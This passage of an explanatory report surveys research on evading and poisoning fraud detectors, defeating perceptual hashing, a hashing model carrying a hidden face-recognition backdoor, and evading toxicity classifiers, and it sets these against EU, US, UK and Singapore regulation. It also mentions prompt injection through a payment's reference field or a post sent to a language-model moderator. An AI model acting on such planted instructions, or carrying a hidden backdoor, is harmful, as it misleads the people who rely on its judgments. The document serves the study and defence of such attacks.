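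More trials would mainly find failures that involve no attacker, such as a model doing badly at a new hospital or with a new scanner, and would do little to reveal a hidden trigger. Nearly three-quarters of the 34 trials had 500 participants or fewer. A trial of 500 patients with no failures shows only that the failure rate on similar patients is probably below 0.6%, and it would not include images altered by an attacker. Manufacturers therefore need to run attack tests as well as trials, but the review by Abulibdeh and colleagues did not count how many do.

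### What European law requires

A company that sells the X-ray program in the European Union must comply with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. The regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to set minimum requirements for protection against unauthorised access, but it does not mention attacks on trained models.

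Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Model poisoning here means tampering with pretrained components used in a system, such as a downloaded checkpoint.

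Article 15 is law, unlike the FDA's draft, but it is less specific about testing. It does not require fuzz or penetration testing, and it sets no minimum for the strength of attack a system must withstand or for its accuracy under attack. The words "where appropriate" leave the manufacturer and the notified body to decide how much is enough. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a product that follows an officially adopted standard is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing these standards.

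Under the Act as originally passed, Article 15 would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, largely because the standards were not ready.

The article's reach is also narrower than its wording suggests, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this has very different results for the four sectors:

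| Sector | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes, for AI medical devices that need a notified body's review |
| Fraud detection | Generally no, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud |
| Content moderation | Generally no, because moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses |
| Driving | Not directly, because vehicles have separate approval rules, although the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to them |

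A bank's fraud detector and a hospital's X-ray program may have the same kind of weakness, but Article 15 requires only the X-ray program's developer to guard against it.

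## How exposed is fraud detection, and what do bank supervisors check?

Criminals already have good reason to mislead the models that detect payment fraud. Worldwide losses from card fraud reached $33.41 billion in 2024, according to *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Banks leave most of the screening to machine learning because it would cost too much to have staff review every payment.

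### How a bank scores a payment

A fraud detector starts with the raw details of a payment, such as the amount, time, and recipient's account and country. It then calculates aggregated features, which summarise the customer's history. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues use features such as the number of payments in the past hour, the total sent in the past month, and whether the recipient is new.

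Suppose a customer's transfers average €150, and a thief who has broken into the account sends €900 to a new recipient. The transfer looks suspicious because it is six times the average. If the thief instead sends six payments of €150 in one day, each amount looks normal, but the day's count rises to six and the new recipient still receives €900 in total.

The model turns these features into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank stops any payment that scores above a threshold. Fraud is rare, so most scores are low and banks usually set the threshold well below 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of lowering the threshold in a model that flags risky loan applications. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 38.1% of the risky applications. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 raised this to 95.2%, but the share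 of flagged applications that were risky fell from 66.6% to 42.6%.

Investigators then have time to review only some of the flagged payments. Carminati and colleagues assume that a bank can inspect about 1% of its transactions each month. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators, who can handle only a fixed number.

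Customers' habits and criminals' methods change, so banks regularly retrain their detectors on recent payments, including the frauds they have confirmed.

### Why payments are harder to manipulate than images

A card thief controls only a few details of each payment and cannot influence the cardholder's history or the bank's internal risk ratings, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can often change every pixel.

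Aggregated features also make attacks harder. An attack program designed for images might calculate that a payment would pass if the customer had sent a total of €300 in the past month at an average of €400 per payment, which no series of payments could produce. Carminati and colleagues point out that the attacker has to find real payments that lead to the desired features, and such payments may not exist.

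Trial and error is also risky for a fraudster. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, note that an attacker can normally query an image classifier many times before using the finished attack. But each query a fraudster makes is a real attempted fraud. The fraudster learns only whether the bank accepted it, and may lose the card if the bank refuses.

In one respect, fraudsters have an easier task than attackers who alter images to fool a model. An altered image usually has to look normal to a person, but fraud investigators see only the few payments that the detector flags, so a payment that would look absurd to them still succeeds if the detector accepts it.

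Zeng and colleagues measured how much these restrictions matter. They attacked small neural networks trained on public financial data and counted how many altered records changed the model's answer and were still valid. A record was invalid if, for example, a card was partly Visa and partly Mastercard, or a loan's instalments did not match its amount, interest rate and term. The table gives averages over three training runs.

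| How the attack handled the restrictions | Online card payments | Loan applications |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them, after which a filter removed invalid records | 0 | 3.7 |
| Kept the records valid during the attack | 93.7 | 2,071.0 |
| Also changed only fields that an attacker controls | 4.3 | 2,832.3 |

Both models look almost perfectly safe in the first row, but only because the attack produced impossible records. A tester who relied on that result alone would badly underestimate the danger to the loan model. The third row shows that the outcome depends on which fields the model relies on. Loan applicants report their own income and choose the amount and purpose of the loan, and the loan model gave such fields a lot of weight. The card model relied more on information the attacker couldn't control.

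The figure of 4.3 doesn't prove that card detectors are safe, because the test let each numerical value move by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, whereas a thief can choose any amount. Zeng and colleagues describe this limit as a stress test, not a model of what attacks cost. The loan data also concern failure to repay rather than fraud.

### Evading a detector

Cartella and colleagues at Sony adapted three attacks designed for images to financial records. They gave most detail on a set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as if they were fraud. The original attacks never succeeded because they stopped once the risk score fell below 0.5, and the model's real threshold was 0.192. With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, though in one, 87% of the altered values were unrealistic, such as a value other than yes or no in a yes-or-no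 field. The success rate stayed at 100% after the researchers allowed only realistic values and ruled out changes to fields such as age and credit history.

They also modified the attacks to avoid fields that a human reviewer would probably check, which cut the number of changes to those fields from 592 to 214 in one attack. In another case, changing one entry about the applicant's current account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, enough for approval.

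The same team then tested a fraud detection system that a business was using. They built a substitute model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted these to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. The researchers kept the details of the system confidential, so nobody else can check how typical it was. This is the only test described here in which altered transactions got past a live system.

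*Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) used data from a large Italian bank to test an attack in which a fraudster imitates the customer's habits. In 2020, Carminati and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, studied a more complex attack on online bank transfers. The attacker has malware on the victim's device, which reveals a month of payments and lets the attacker make new ones. The attacker also trains a substitute detector on an old set of bank records, tries out possible payments on it, and submits only those it accepts.

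The researchers used about a million real transfers from two periods and added artificial frauds, since the real data had none. They attacked six detectors, including Banksealer, which the bank then used. For each victim, the attacker planned 20 payments of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. The table shows the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the target detector.

| Detector | Ordinary test frauds missed | Attacker's payments missed |
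|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 3.8% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct each other's errors) | 6.4% | 80–87% |
| Random forest combined with an anomaly detector | 10.3% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 53.8% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 75–95% |

The random forest is the clearest evidence of a dormant weakness, because it caught almost all ordinary frauds but missed most of those designed to evade it. Banksealer missed most of the ordinary test frauds too, so we can learn little about the attack from its result. The researchers kept the settings the bank's analysts had chosen for Banksealer, but tuned the other detectors to the test data.

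A fraud detector can miss most of an attacker's payments and still catch most attacks. When the attacker planned 20 small payments per victim, the random forest missed 63% of those submitted, but in 93% of cases it caught at least one. With five large payments, it caught at least one in 68% of cases. Splitting a theft into more payments makes each one less conspicuous but gives the bank more chances to detect the theft.

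Knowing which features the detector used did not make the attacker much more successful. An attacker with a perfect copy of the detector was never caught, because the copy showed in advance which payments would pass.

### Learning from refusals

Few thieves have bank records or malware on their victims' devices, so Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack that needs neither. Their program uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It proposes a payment, receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if not, and gradually shifts towards choices that succeed.

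The researchers compared it with a mimicry attack that copies the statistics of genuine payments. Each target combined a trained model with a rule that rejected any payment with an extreme value. In the results below, the attacker could not control features based on the history of the card or shop. The features of the real payments were anonymous, so the researchers randomly chose a quarter of the features for the attacker to control.

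| Payments and detector | Success in first 300 attempts | Success in first 4,000 attempts | Best mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, random forest | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated payments, neural network | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real card payments, random forest | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real card payments, neural network | 88% | 96% | 26% |

On the simulated payments, the random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attack gained little. A thief who failed in 76% of the first 300 attempts would also lose 228 cards if the bank blocked the card after each failure. The neural network missed about as many ordinary frauds, 19%, but the attack soon evaded it almost every time.

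The detectors did not change during the 4,000 attempts, whereas a real bank would probably retrain its model or investigate long before that many attempts. The researchers also trained and tested the detectors on equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent payments, although genuine payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones in practice.

In both this study and the one by Carminati and colleagues, random forests resisted attack better than neural networks. This doesn't hold for every model built from decision trees. In one unrestricted test on card payments by Zeng and colleagues, a neural network did better than XGBoost, but XGBoost did better once they removed invalid records.

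They also tested defences against an attacker who keeps records valid and changes only permitted fields. They measured accuracy with PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks frauds above genuine payments. Adversarial training raised the loan model's score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's 0.308 without an attack. For online card payments, the score rose only from 0.412 to 0.453. Limiting extreme input values did not help reliably, probably because an attacker can stay within the normal range.

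### How missed fraud becomes training data

A fraudster can influence a detector's training without access to the bank's database. The bank labels a payment as fraud if an investigator confirms it or a customer complains. It normally treats the rest as legitimate, including any fraud that nobody noticed, and retrains the detector on these labels.

Suppose criminals make 250 payments of a new kind. The detector stops 50 of them, and nobody reports the other 200. The next training set then contains 50 such payments labelled as fraud and 200 labelled as legitimate. A model that fits these data well would give similar payments a risk score of about 0.2. If the bank's threshold is 0.3, all such payments will now pass.

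In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues turned this into a deliberate attack. The simulated attacker first finds payments that get past the detector, as in the study by Carminati and colleagues. After the bank retrains on these payments, the attacker sends more and larger ones, then repeats the process. The simulation covered two months and 30 victims. The bank retrained every one or two weeks, and the choice of interval made little difference to most results.

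The table shows four of the six detectors, retrained every two weeks. The ranges cover three strategies, from cautious to greedy. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector still had other bank records and the victims' past payments.

| Detector | Victims protected, attacker has no knowledge of detector | Amount stolen, no knowledge | Amount stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87–91% | €42,000–65,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
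| XGBoost | 71–72% | €147,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Neural network | 54–62% | €218,000–309,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Support vector machine (a simple linear model) | 57–67% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector was never caught, but getting that knowledge would normally require help from inside the bank. The other results also assume a lot, because the attacker needs payment records, which banks seldom release, and malware on each victim's device.

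It is hard to tell how much of the damage came from poisoning. Every run included retraining, and the attacker was programmed to increase the amounts regardless of retraining. Each accepted payment also became part of the victim's history, which made the next one look more normal even before the bank retrained the model. To isolate the effect of poisoning, a researcher would have to repeat the attack on a detector that never trains on the missed frauds.

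The simulated customers also never complained, so the bank protected a victim only if its detector flagged a payment. Real customers would often notice that thousands of euros were missing, and a complaint corrects the payment's label. The danger is therefore greatest where customers seldom check their accounts or the bank retrains its detector before complaints arrive.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that poisoning may be impractical because a bank processes so many payments that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to affect its training. In the simulations by Paladini and colleagues, frauds accepted from an attacker with limited knowledge made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of transactions. But those simulations don't isolate the effect of retraining, so they don't settle whether poisoning is practical.

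*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) offers some support for the sceptical view. It describes a detector that learns what legitimate accounts look like and flags those that differ. The researchers mixed fraud into the supposedly legitimate training data. On one dataset, contamination at the natural level of 0.8% did no harm, but at 10% the detector's success against one type of disguised fraud fell from 80.5% to 39.0%. A stricter threshold may explain part of this fall, since the researchers also set the threshold using contaminated data and false alarms fell from 4.6% to 2.7%. On a second dataset, the same contamination made almost no difference.

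Paladini and colleagues proposed a defence for banks based on adversarial training. The bank copies real payments, keeping the amount and time but changing details that a thief imitating a customer finds hard to copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. If an altered payment fools the bank's current detector, the bank labels it as fraud and adds it to the training data. With this defence, XGBoost stopped the attack almost completely unless the attacker knew the whole system. The random forest protected at least 95.6% of victims.

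The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A bank with 5,000 false alarms a month would get roughly 700 to 4,100 more. The defence helped one detector, the random forest combined with an anomaly detector, less than the others, and in one case it increased the amount of money lost.

### Ordinary adaptation and attacks on the model

Fraudsters changed their methods long before banks used machine learning. If a bank starts blocking large foreign transfers, fraudsters may switch to small domestic ones. They can do this without knowing that a model exists, and the bank can often respond by retraining its model on the new frauds.

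An attacker searches for the model's particular errors. They may train a substitute model, record which payments the bank refuses, or send payments to change what the model learns. Retraining is a less reliable response because it can add the attacker's payments to the training data as legitimate examples.

Ordinary fraud and attacks on the model overlap in practice. A thief who makes a small purchase to check whether a stolen card still works also learns a little about the detector. In either case, the bank may see the same rise in missed fraud. Long runs of similar attempts with small variations would be better evidence of an attack on the model.

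There is some evidence that most fraudsters do not go to such lengths. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the cardholder's usual behaviour seldom influences a thief's first purchase with a stolen card. Researchers carried out all the attacks in this section as experiments, which show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often criminals use them.

### What US supervisors expect

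On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators issued new guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced its main guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

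The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may also need it if they use many models or complex ones. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices.

The SR 26-2 guidance covers machine learning models that score payments but not fixed rules, so it covers only part of a typical fraud detection system. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although it says that banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. If a bank used a language model to summarise suspicious payments for its investigators, a fraudster could write an instruction to that model in a payment's reference field, and the guidance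 would not cover the model. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

The guidance mentions neither adversarial testing nor data poisoning. The FDA's draft for medical devices is also non-binding, but it lists both poisoning and evasion. Some of the general checks in SR 26-2 could still expose a weakness.

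Validation evaluates whether a model works as expected and what its limits are, normally before first use. It includes a review of the model's design and the choice of data. A good reviewer might ask how the bank decides that a payment was legitimate, and discover that missed fraud is labelled as legitimate in the training data. The guidance also mentions testing on data from a later period than the training data. Such a test would reveal a detector that fails on newer kinds of fraud, but only those the bank has already recognised, and it would not include payments designed to evade this particular model.

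A bank that retrains its fraud model every week also has to decide how much to retest it each time. The guidance says validation should take account of how often a model changes, but it sets no minimum.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's answers with what happened. Suppose a bank handles 500,000 payments, of which 5,000 are fraudulent, and its detector normally misses 300 of them. An attacker then gets another 100 fraudulent payments through. If the victims report them, the number of missed frauds rises to 400. Chance would typically shift that number by only about 17, so the bank should notice. If nobody reports them, the bank records them as legitimate. The detector also classified them as legitimate, so the analysis counts them as 100 correct answers.

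Banks that buy a detector should learn how the supplier designed it, what data it used and how well it performs. They should also keep comparing its results with real outcomes, which could reveal that it works poorly for their own customers. But the guidance acknowledges that suppliers may withhold the code, data or methods, which would make weaknesses harder to find. Even a bank that received everything might not find a backdoor like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example, which no efficient test can detect.

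SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough influence to bring about changes. These experts could attack the detector, but the guidance does not direct them to.

### Testing in the EU, the UK and Singapore

The European Union requires some banks to undergo simulated attacks under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers the security of financial firms' computer systems. Supervisors select the firms that must undergo this threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testers study the criminals most likely to attack the firm, then imitate their methods on the live systems that support its critical functions.

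In these tests, testers who broke into a bank's network might be able to raise the fraud detector's threshold, replace its model file or change the labels in its training data. But DORA does not specifically require them to look for payments that the model wrongly accepts. A bank can therefore do well in a test even if an outsider could fool the detector without breaking in. The AI Act does not fill this gap, because it exempts fraud detection from its high-risk list.

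The UK's approach is closer to the American one. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It sets out principles for identifying, developing, validating and monitoring models, so it covers the models themselves. It mainly addresses errors in models and their misuse by banks, rather than attacks on them.

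Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The consultation draft applies to all financial institutions and includes generative AI and AI agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Under the draft, firms would keep a list of their AI systems, judge how much each one matters, and control risks from data collection through testing to monitoring. Like SS1/23, the draft covers the model as well as the systems around it.

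| Rules or guidance | Main subject | Does it reach the fraud model? |
|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Model risk | Yes, through validation and monitoring, but without mentioning attacks |
| EU, DORA | Security of computer systems | Only if testers include the model among their targets |
| UK, SS1/23 | Model risk | Yes, at the banks it covers, mainly to find errors and misuse |
| Singapore, 2025 draft | AI risk | Yes, including generative AI and agents |

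A bank could combine the two approaches by having its penetration testers attack the fraud model as well as the network. They could train a substitute model, design payments that it accepts, and send a few of them between accounts the bank controls.

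## How exposed is content moderation, and what do online safety regulators check?

Online platforms use two main tools to find prohibited material. Perceptual hashing checks whether an upload is a copy of an image or video on a list of known material. Classifiers predict whether material that nobody has reviewed before, such as a new comment, is prohibited. Someone who wants to get past either tool can often keep trying, because they lose much less when a post is blocked than a fraudster does when a stolen card is refused.

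### How image matching works

A perceptual hash changes gradually as a picture changes, so similar pictures get similar hashes. The platform counts how many bits of an upload's hash differ from each hash on the list and flags the upload if any count is at or below a chosen threshold. The hashes that developers use to check model files wouldn't work for finding copies of a photograph. They change completely if a single pixel or character changes, so anyone could escape detection by resizing the photograph.

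Suppose that a prohibited image has the eight-bit hash 10110010, and that three people upload pictures:

| Upload | Hash | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Resized copy | 10110110 | 1 |
| Unrelated beach photograph | 00111010 | 2 |
| Cropped copy with a caption | 10010111 | 3 |

No threshold lets the platform catch both copies without also flagging the innocent beach photograph. With a threshold of 1, it catches the resized copy but misses the cropped one. At 3, it catches both copies but also flags the beach photograph.

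Longer hashes make accidental matches rarer, and the hashes used in practice commonly have 64 to 256 bits. But a platform handles a great many pictures and compares each with a long list. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, estimated how many false matches five kinds of hash would produce. They used a list of 100,000 ordinary photographs and scaled the results to 4.5 billion images a day, the number people shared on WhatsApp in 2017.

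| Hash | False matches a day, lowest threshold tested | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ (developed by Facebook) | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| pHash, without rounding to bits | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

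These numbers are far higher than they would be if the hashes of unrelated pictures were spread evenly over the possible values. At the lowest pHash threshold, 6 bits out of 64, an even spread would produce only a few thousand false matches a day by chance, rather than 2 million. Real photographs have a lot in common, such as a bright sky above darker ground, so their hashes probably cluster.

Longer lists produce more false matches. With 500,000 listed images, PDQ wrongly flagged 0.11% of pictures at the lowest threshold, or about 5 million a day. A platform could reduce false matches by setting a still lower threshold, but it would then miss more altered copies.

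### Altering a picture to escape or force a match

Jain and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could alter a listed picture so that it no longer matched. The attacker could compute the hash of any picture but did not need to know how the hash worked. For each kind of hash, the researchers did ten runs, altering 1,000 pictures in each. Every altered picture no longer matched at any of the three thresholds, except one that still matched under aHash.

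The altered pictures kept their content. Even at the highest thresholds, changes that the researchers considered imperceptible prevented a match for 73.4% of pictures with PDQ and for 83.5% to 100% with the other hashes.

The obvious defences did not help much:

- A platform could add altered copies to its list. The researchers made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures, and the hashes of these versions were typically about as far from each other as the threshold. Listing one version would therefore often fail to catch the next.
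- It could report a user only after several matches. In a simple model, an offender sent 100 altered illegal pictures among 1,000, and an innocent user sent 1,000 harmless ones. The system was about equally likely to flag both users.
- It could raise the threshold. With 500,000 listed images and the highest threshold, only 3.4% of altered pictures escaped pHash. But at that threshold pHash flagged 73% of innocent pictures even with the shorter list, so it was matching almost everything.

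The opposite attack makes a harmless picture match the list. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tried this on NeuralHash, which Apple had designed to detect child sexual abuse material in photographs uploaded to iCloud. NeuralHash uses a neural network with 1.8 million parameters to describe a picture in 128 numbers, then converts these to a 96-bit hash. An attacker who has a copy of the network can use its gradients to work out how to alter a picture, as with any other classifier.

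The researchers used 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the list of illegal images. They altered 10,000 unrelated pictures and made 90.8% of them match a listed hash exactly. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour that were often hard to notice. Someone who spread such pictures could overwhelm the staff who review matches, or cause an innocent person's account to be flagged. Apple planned to store its list on devices only in encrypted form, so an attacker would first have to get some of the listed hashes elsewhere. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

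An attacker may not need access to the hash a platform uses. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), an analysis of the risks of scanning on users' devices, reports that alterations that defeat one hash often defeat others. It also cites successful attacks on systems that ran on company servers and limited the number of queries.

### The Christchurch video

People have defeated matching systems outside the laboratory without any calculation. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. Up to 300,000 copies, or about one in five of those it found, therefore reached the site before Facebook removed them.

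Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some were recordings of a screen playing it, which were hard to match by their images, so the company began matching the sound as well.

The figures include only copies that Facebook found, so the share that got through may have been higher. They also don't show how many people were trying to evade the filter. Some people may have shortened the video or added a caption for other reasons, and some copies may have gone up before Facebook had listed that version. The case is good evidence that ordinary editing by many people can get past a matching system, but not that anyone used the calculated attacks that Jain and Struppek tested.

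### A face recogniser hidden in a hashing model

A supplier can also plant a weakness in its matching system. Some governments have considered requiring messaging services to scan pictures on users' phones before encryption hides them from the service. Supporters argue that such a system poses little risk to privacy because it can only find copies of known illegal images.

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, built a hashing model that could also search for a particular person. They assumed an attacker who supplies the hashing model, can add a few images to the list, and sees the pictures the system flags. An intelligence agency that provided the system could be in this position.

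The researchers started with the design that won a Facebook competition for finding copied images. They trained ten ordinary models and ten with a hidden function, each targeting a different person. The second group learned to give similar hashes to edited copies of a picture and, at the same time, to different photographs of the target. Training also pushed apart the hashes of different photographs of anyone else, so that the models did not become general face recognisers.

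The table gives the median results.

| Measure | Ordinary models | Models with the hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Copied images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of flagged copies that were real copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photographs of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of other people matched to that person | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per million photographs, searching for the target | 5.7 | 82.7 |

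A tester could not tell the two groups apart by measuring only how well the models find copies. Testing face recognition on randomly selected people would not help either, because the models recognise only the target.

The trigger for this backdoor is an entry on the list, a hash that represents the target's face. Until somebody adds it, the model has nothing to match the target's photographs against. One entry was usually enough, because the model gave all the target's photographs such similar hashes. To disguise the entry, the researchers altered an unrelated picture, again using dogs in place of illegal images, so that it had the required hash but looked almost unchanged. An auditor who inspected the list would see what appeared to be one more illegal image. With the disguised entry, the system still found 67.2% of the target's new photographs.

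The hidden search would also flag many other people. If users sent 10 million photographs of faces, 100 of them showing the target, then at the median rates the system would flag about 67 of those 100 and about 827 photographs of other people. The attacker would have to check about 13 flagged photographs for each one of the target, which is little work for an agency searching for one person. The extra false alarms could reveal the hidden search, but only to somebody who knew how many to expect. Results also varied widely between targets.

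### Classifiers for comments and posts

Matching cannot find newly written insults or threats. One of the most studied classifiers for finding them is Perspective, developed by Google and its sister unit Jigsaw. It scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning roughly how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion. The developers trained it on comments rated by panels of ten people.

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) showed that small changes to an abusive phrase could greatly lower its toxicity score while readers still understood it. Perspective returned scores immediately, and publishers could show them to people as they typed. This may encourage a polite user to rephrase a harsh remark, but it also lets an abusive user reword an insult until the score falls.

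Later tests still found problems after updates. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a set of test comments around kinds of abuse that such systems tend to miss. They found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories, although Google had recently reported impressive results for a new version.

*Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which concentrates on negation, reports that Perspective had still not improved significantly since the 2017 study. "You are an idiot" and "you are not an idiot" have opposite meanings, but a classifier that relies too much on the word "idiot" may treat them alike. This kind of error mostly causes platforms to remove harmless comments. *Not-in-Perspective* also notes that the developers advised against using the software for fully automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". The New York Times had planned to use it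 to flag comments for human moderators, which is safer because moderators can correct false alarms, although they would not catch harmful comments that nobody flags.

All three studies examined the same product, largely because outsiders could test it. Their results provide little evidence of how well the large platforms' private classifiers would do.

A platform can instead give a language model its written rules and ask whether a post breaks them. The model can consider more context, but a user can try prompt injection by writing an instruction to the model in the post. Compressing the model can also activate a hidden weakness, as in the attack on a moderation adapter described earlier.

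If a platform trains its classifier on user reports, users can influence the classifier through what they report. Suppose a political slogan appears in 1,000 harmless posts a week, and users normally report 20 of them. An organised group that dislikes the slogan reports another 580. If the platform treats every reported post as a violation, 60% of the posts with the slogan in its next training set will have the wrong label, and the new classifier may start removing posts that contain the slogan.

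A platform can make this kind of data poisoning much harder by having moderators confirm reports before it trains on them, and by limiting how much weight it gives to any one account's reports. In this example, moderators would have to check a large share of the reports, because a program that only counts complaints would give heavy weight to 600 about one slogan.

### What EU law requires of platforms

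The robustness requirements in the EU's AI Act generally don't cover moderation systems, so the main law for them is the Digital Services Act of 2022. It does not specify which filters platforms must use. It also prohibits governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post, as the technology law society SCL explains in *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*.

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the serious risks that their services create, such as the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must consider how their moderation systems affect these risks, and whether people could increase the risks by manipulating the service, including with automated tools. Attacks on a classifier or a matching system fit this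 description well, but the Act does not specify which attacks a platform must test or what result counts as a pass.

Platforms must also publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated tools they use. Attacks may not show up in these figures. If a platform's filter removes a million posts and the platform restores 20,000 of them on appeal, it could report an error rate of 2%. That rate counts only posts that the filter wrongly removed, whereas a successful evasion leaves a post online. To estimate how many prohibited posts the filter missed, the platform would have to check a sample of the posts it left up. Even then, a few hundred altered images among billions would hardly affect the estimate.

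The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year of whether they have met their duties under the Act, and must give the auditors access to the data and premises they need. The Act does not require auditors to attack a platform's systems, so they could confirm that the platform assessed the risk of manipulation and published an error rate, but never test whether an altered picture gets past the filter.

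Regulators can also ask a large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. They could use this power to ask which attacks the platform has tried on its filters and how many succeeded.

### Ofcom's standards for detection tools

British law goes further in telling platforms what technology to use. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom publishes codes of recommended measures. Its first code on illegal content, from December 2024, recommended that certain services check uploads against lists of known child sexual abuse images and web addresses. In May 2026 Ofcom added hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Ofcom expected the change to take effect that autumn if Parliament approved it, according to *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026),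 a summary by the regulatory news service MLex.

Ofcom can also order a particular service to use a particular kind of product to find terrorism content that people share publicly, or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content that they share publicly or privately. Ofcom must first accredit the product against minimum standards of accuracy. The UK government published these standards on 4 September 2026 in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

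Ofcom had set out its advice four months earlier in Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026). Under the draft, assessors score a product on four principles: technical performance, fairness and robustness (30% each), and maintainability (10%). They give each of the developer's answers 5 points for thorough evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 for inadequate or misleading evidence, then convert the points to a score out of 100. A product needs at least 60 overall and on each principle, at least 80 for its performance measurements, and at least 40 on every other objective. Developers must measure false positives, but the draft sets no maximum rate.

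The standards do cover deliberate alteration. One objective is for a product to respond effectively to "a wide range of adversarial attacks" while remaining accurate. The draft defines such attacks as manipulation of the input data, such as evasion and injection. This definition excludes poisoned training data and planted backdoors, although another objective covers how the developer protected the integrity of the algorithm.

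A product can satisfy the attack objective with little evidence that it resists attacks. Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy* lists three sample questions for it. They ask how the developer deals with attempts to get round the product, how it adapts to new kinds of alteration, and how the product withstands advanced attacks in simulations. Suppose that a developer scores 5 on the first question, 1 on the next, and 0 on the one about simulated attacks:

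(5 + 1 + 0) ÷ 15 = 0.4, or 40 out of 100

This is exactly the pass mark. The robustness principle has 20 sample questions, so the question on simulated attacks is worth 5 of the principle's 100 points. Robustness makes up 30% of the overall score, so a zero on that question would lower the overall score by only 1.5 points. Ofcom may choose different questions when it starts accrediting products.

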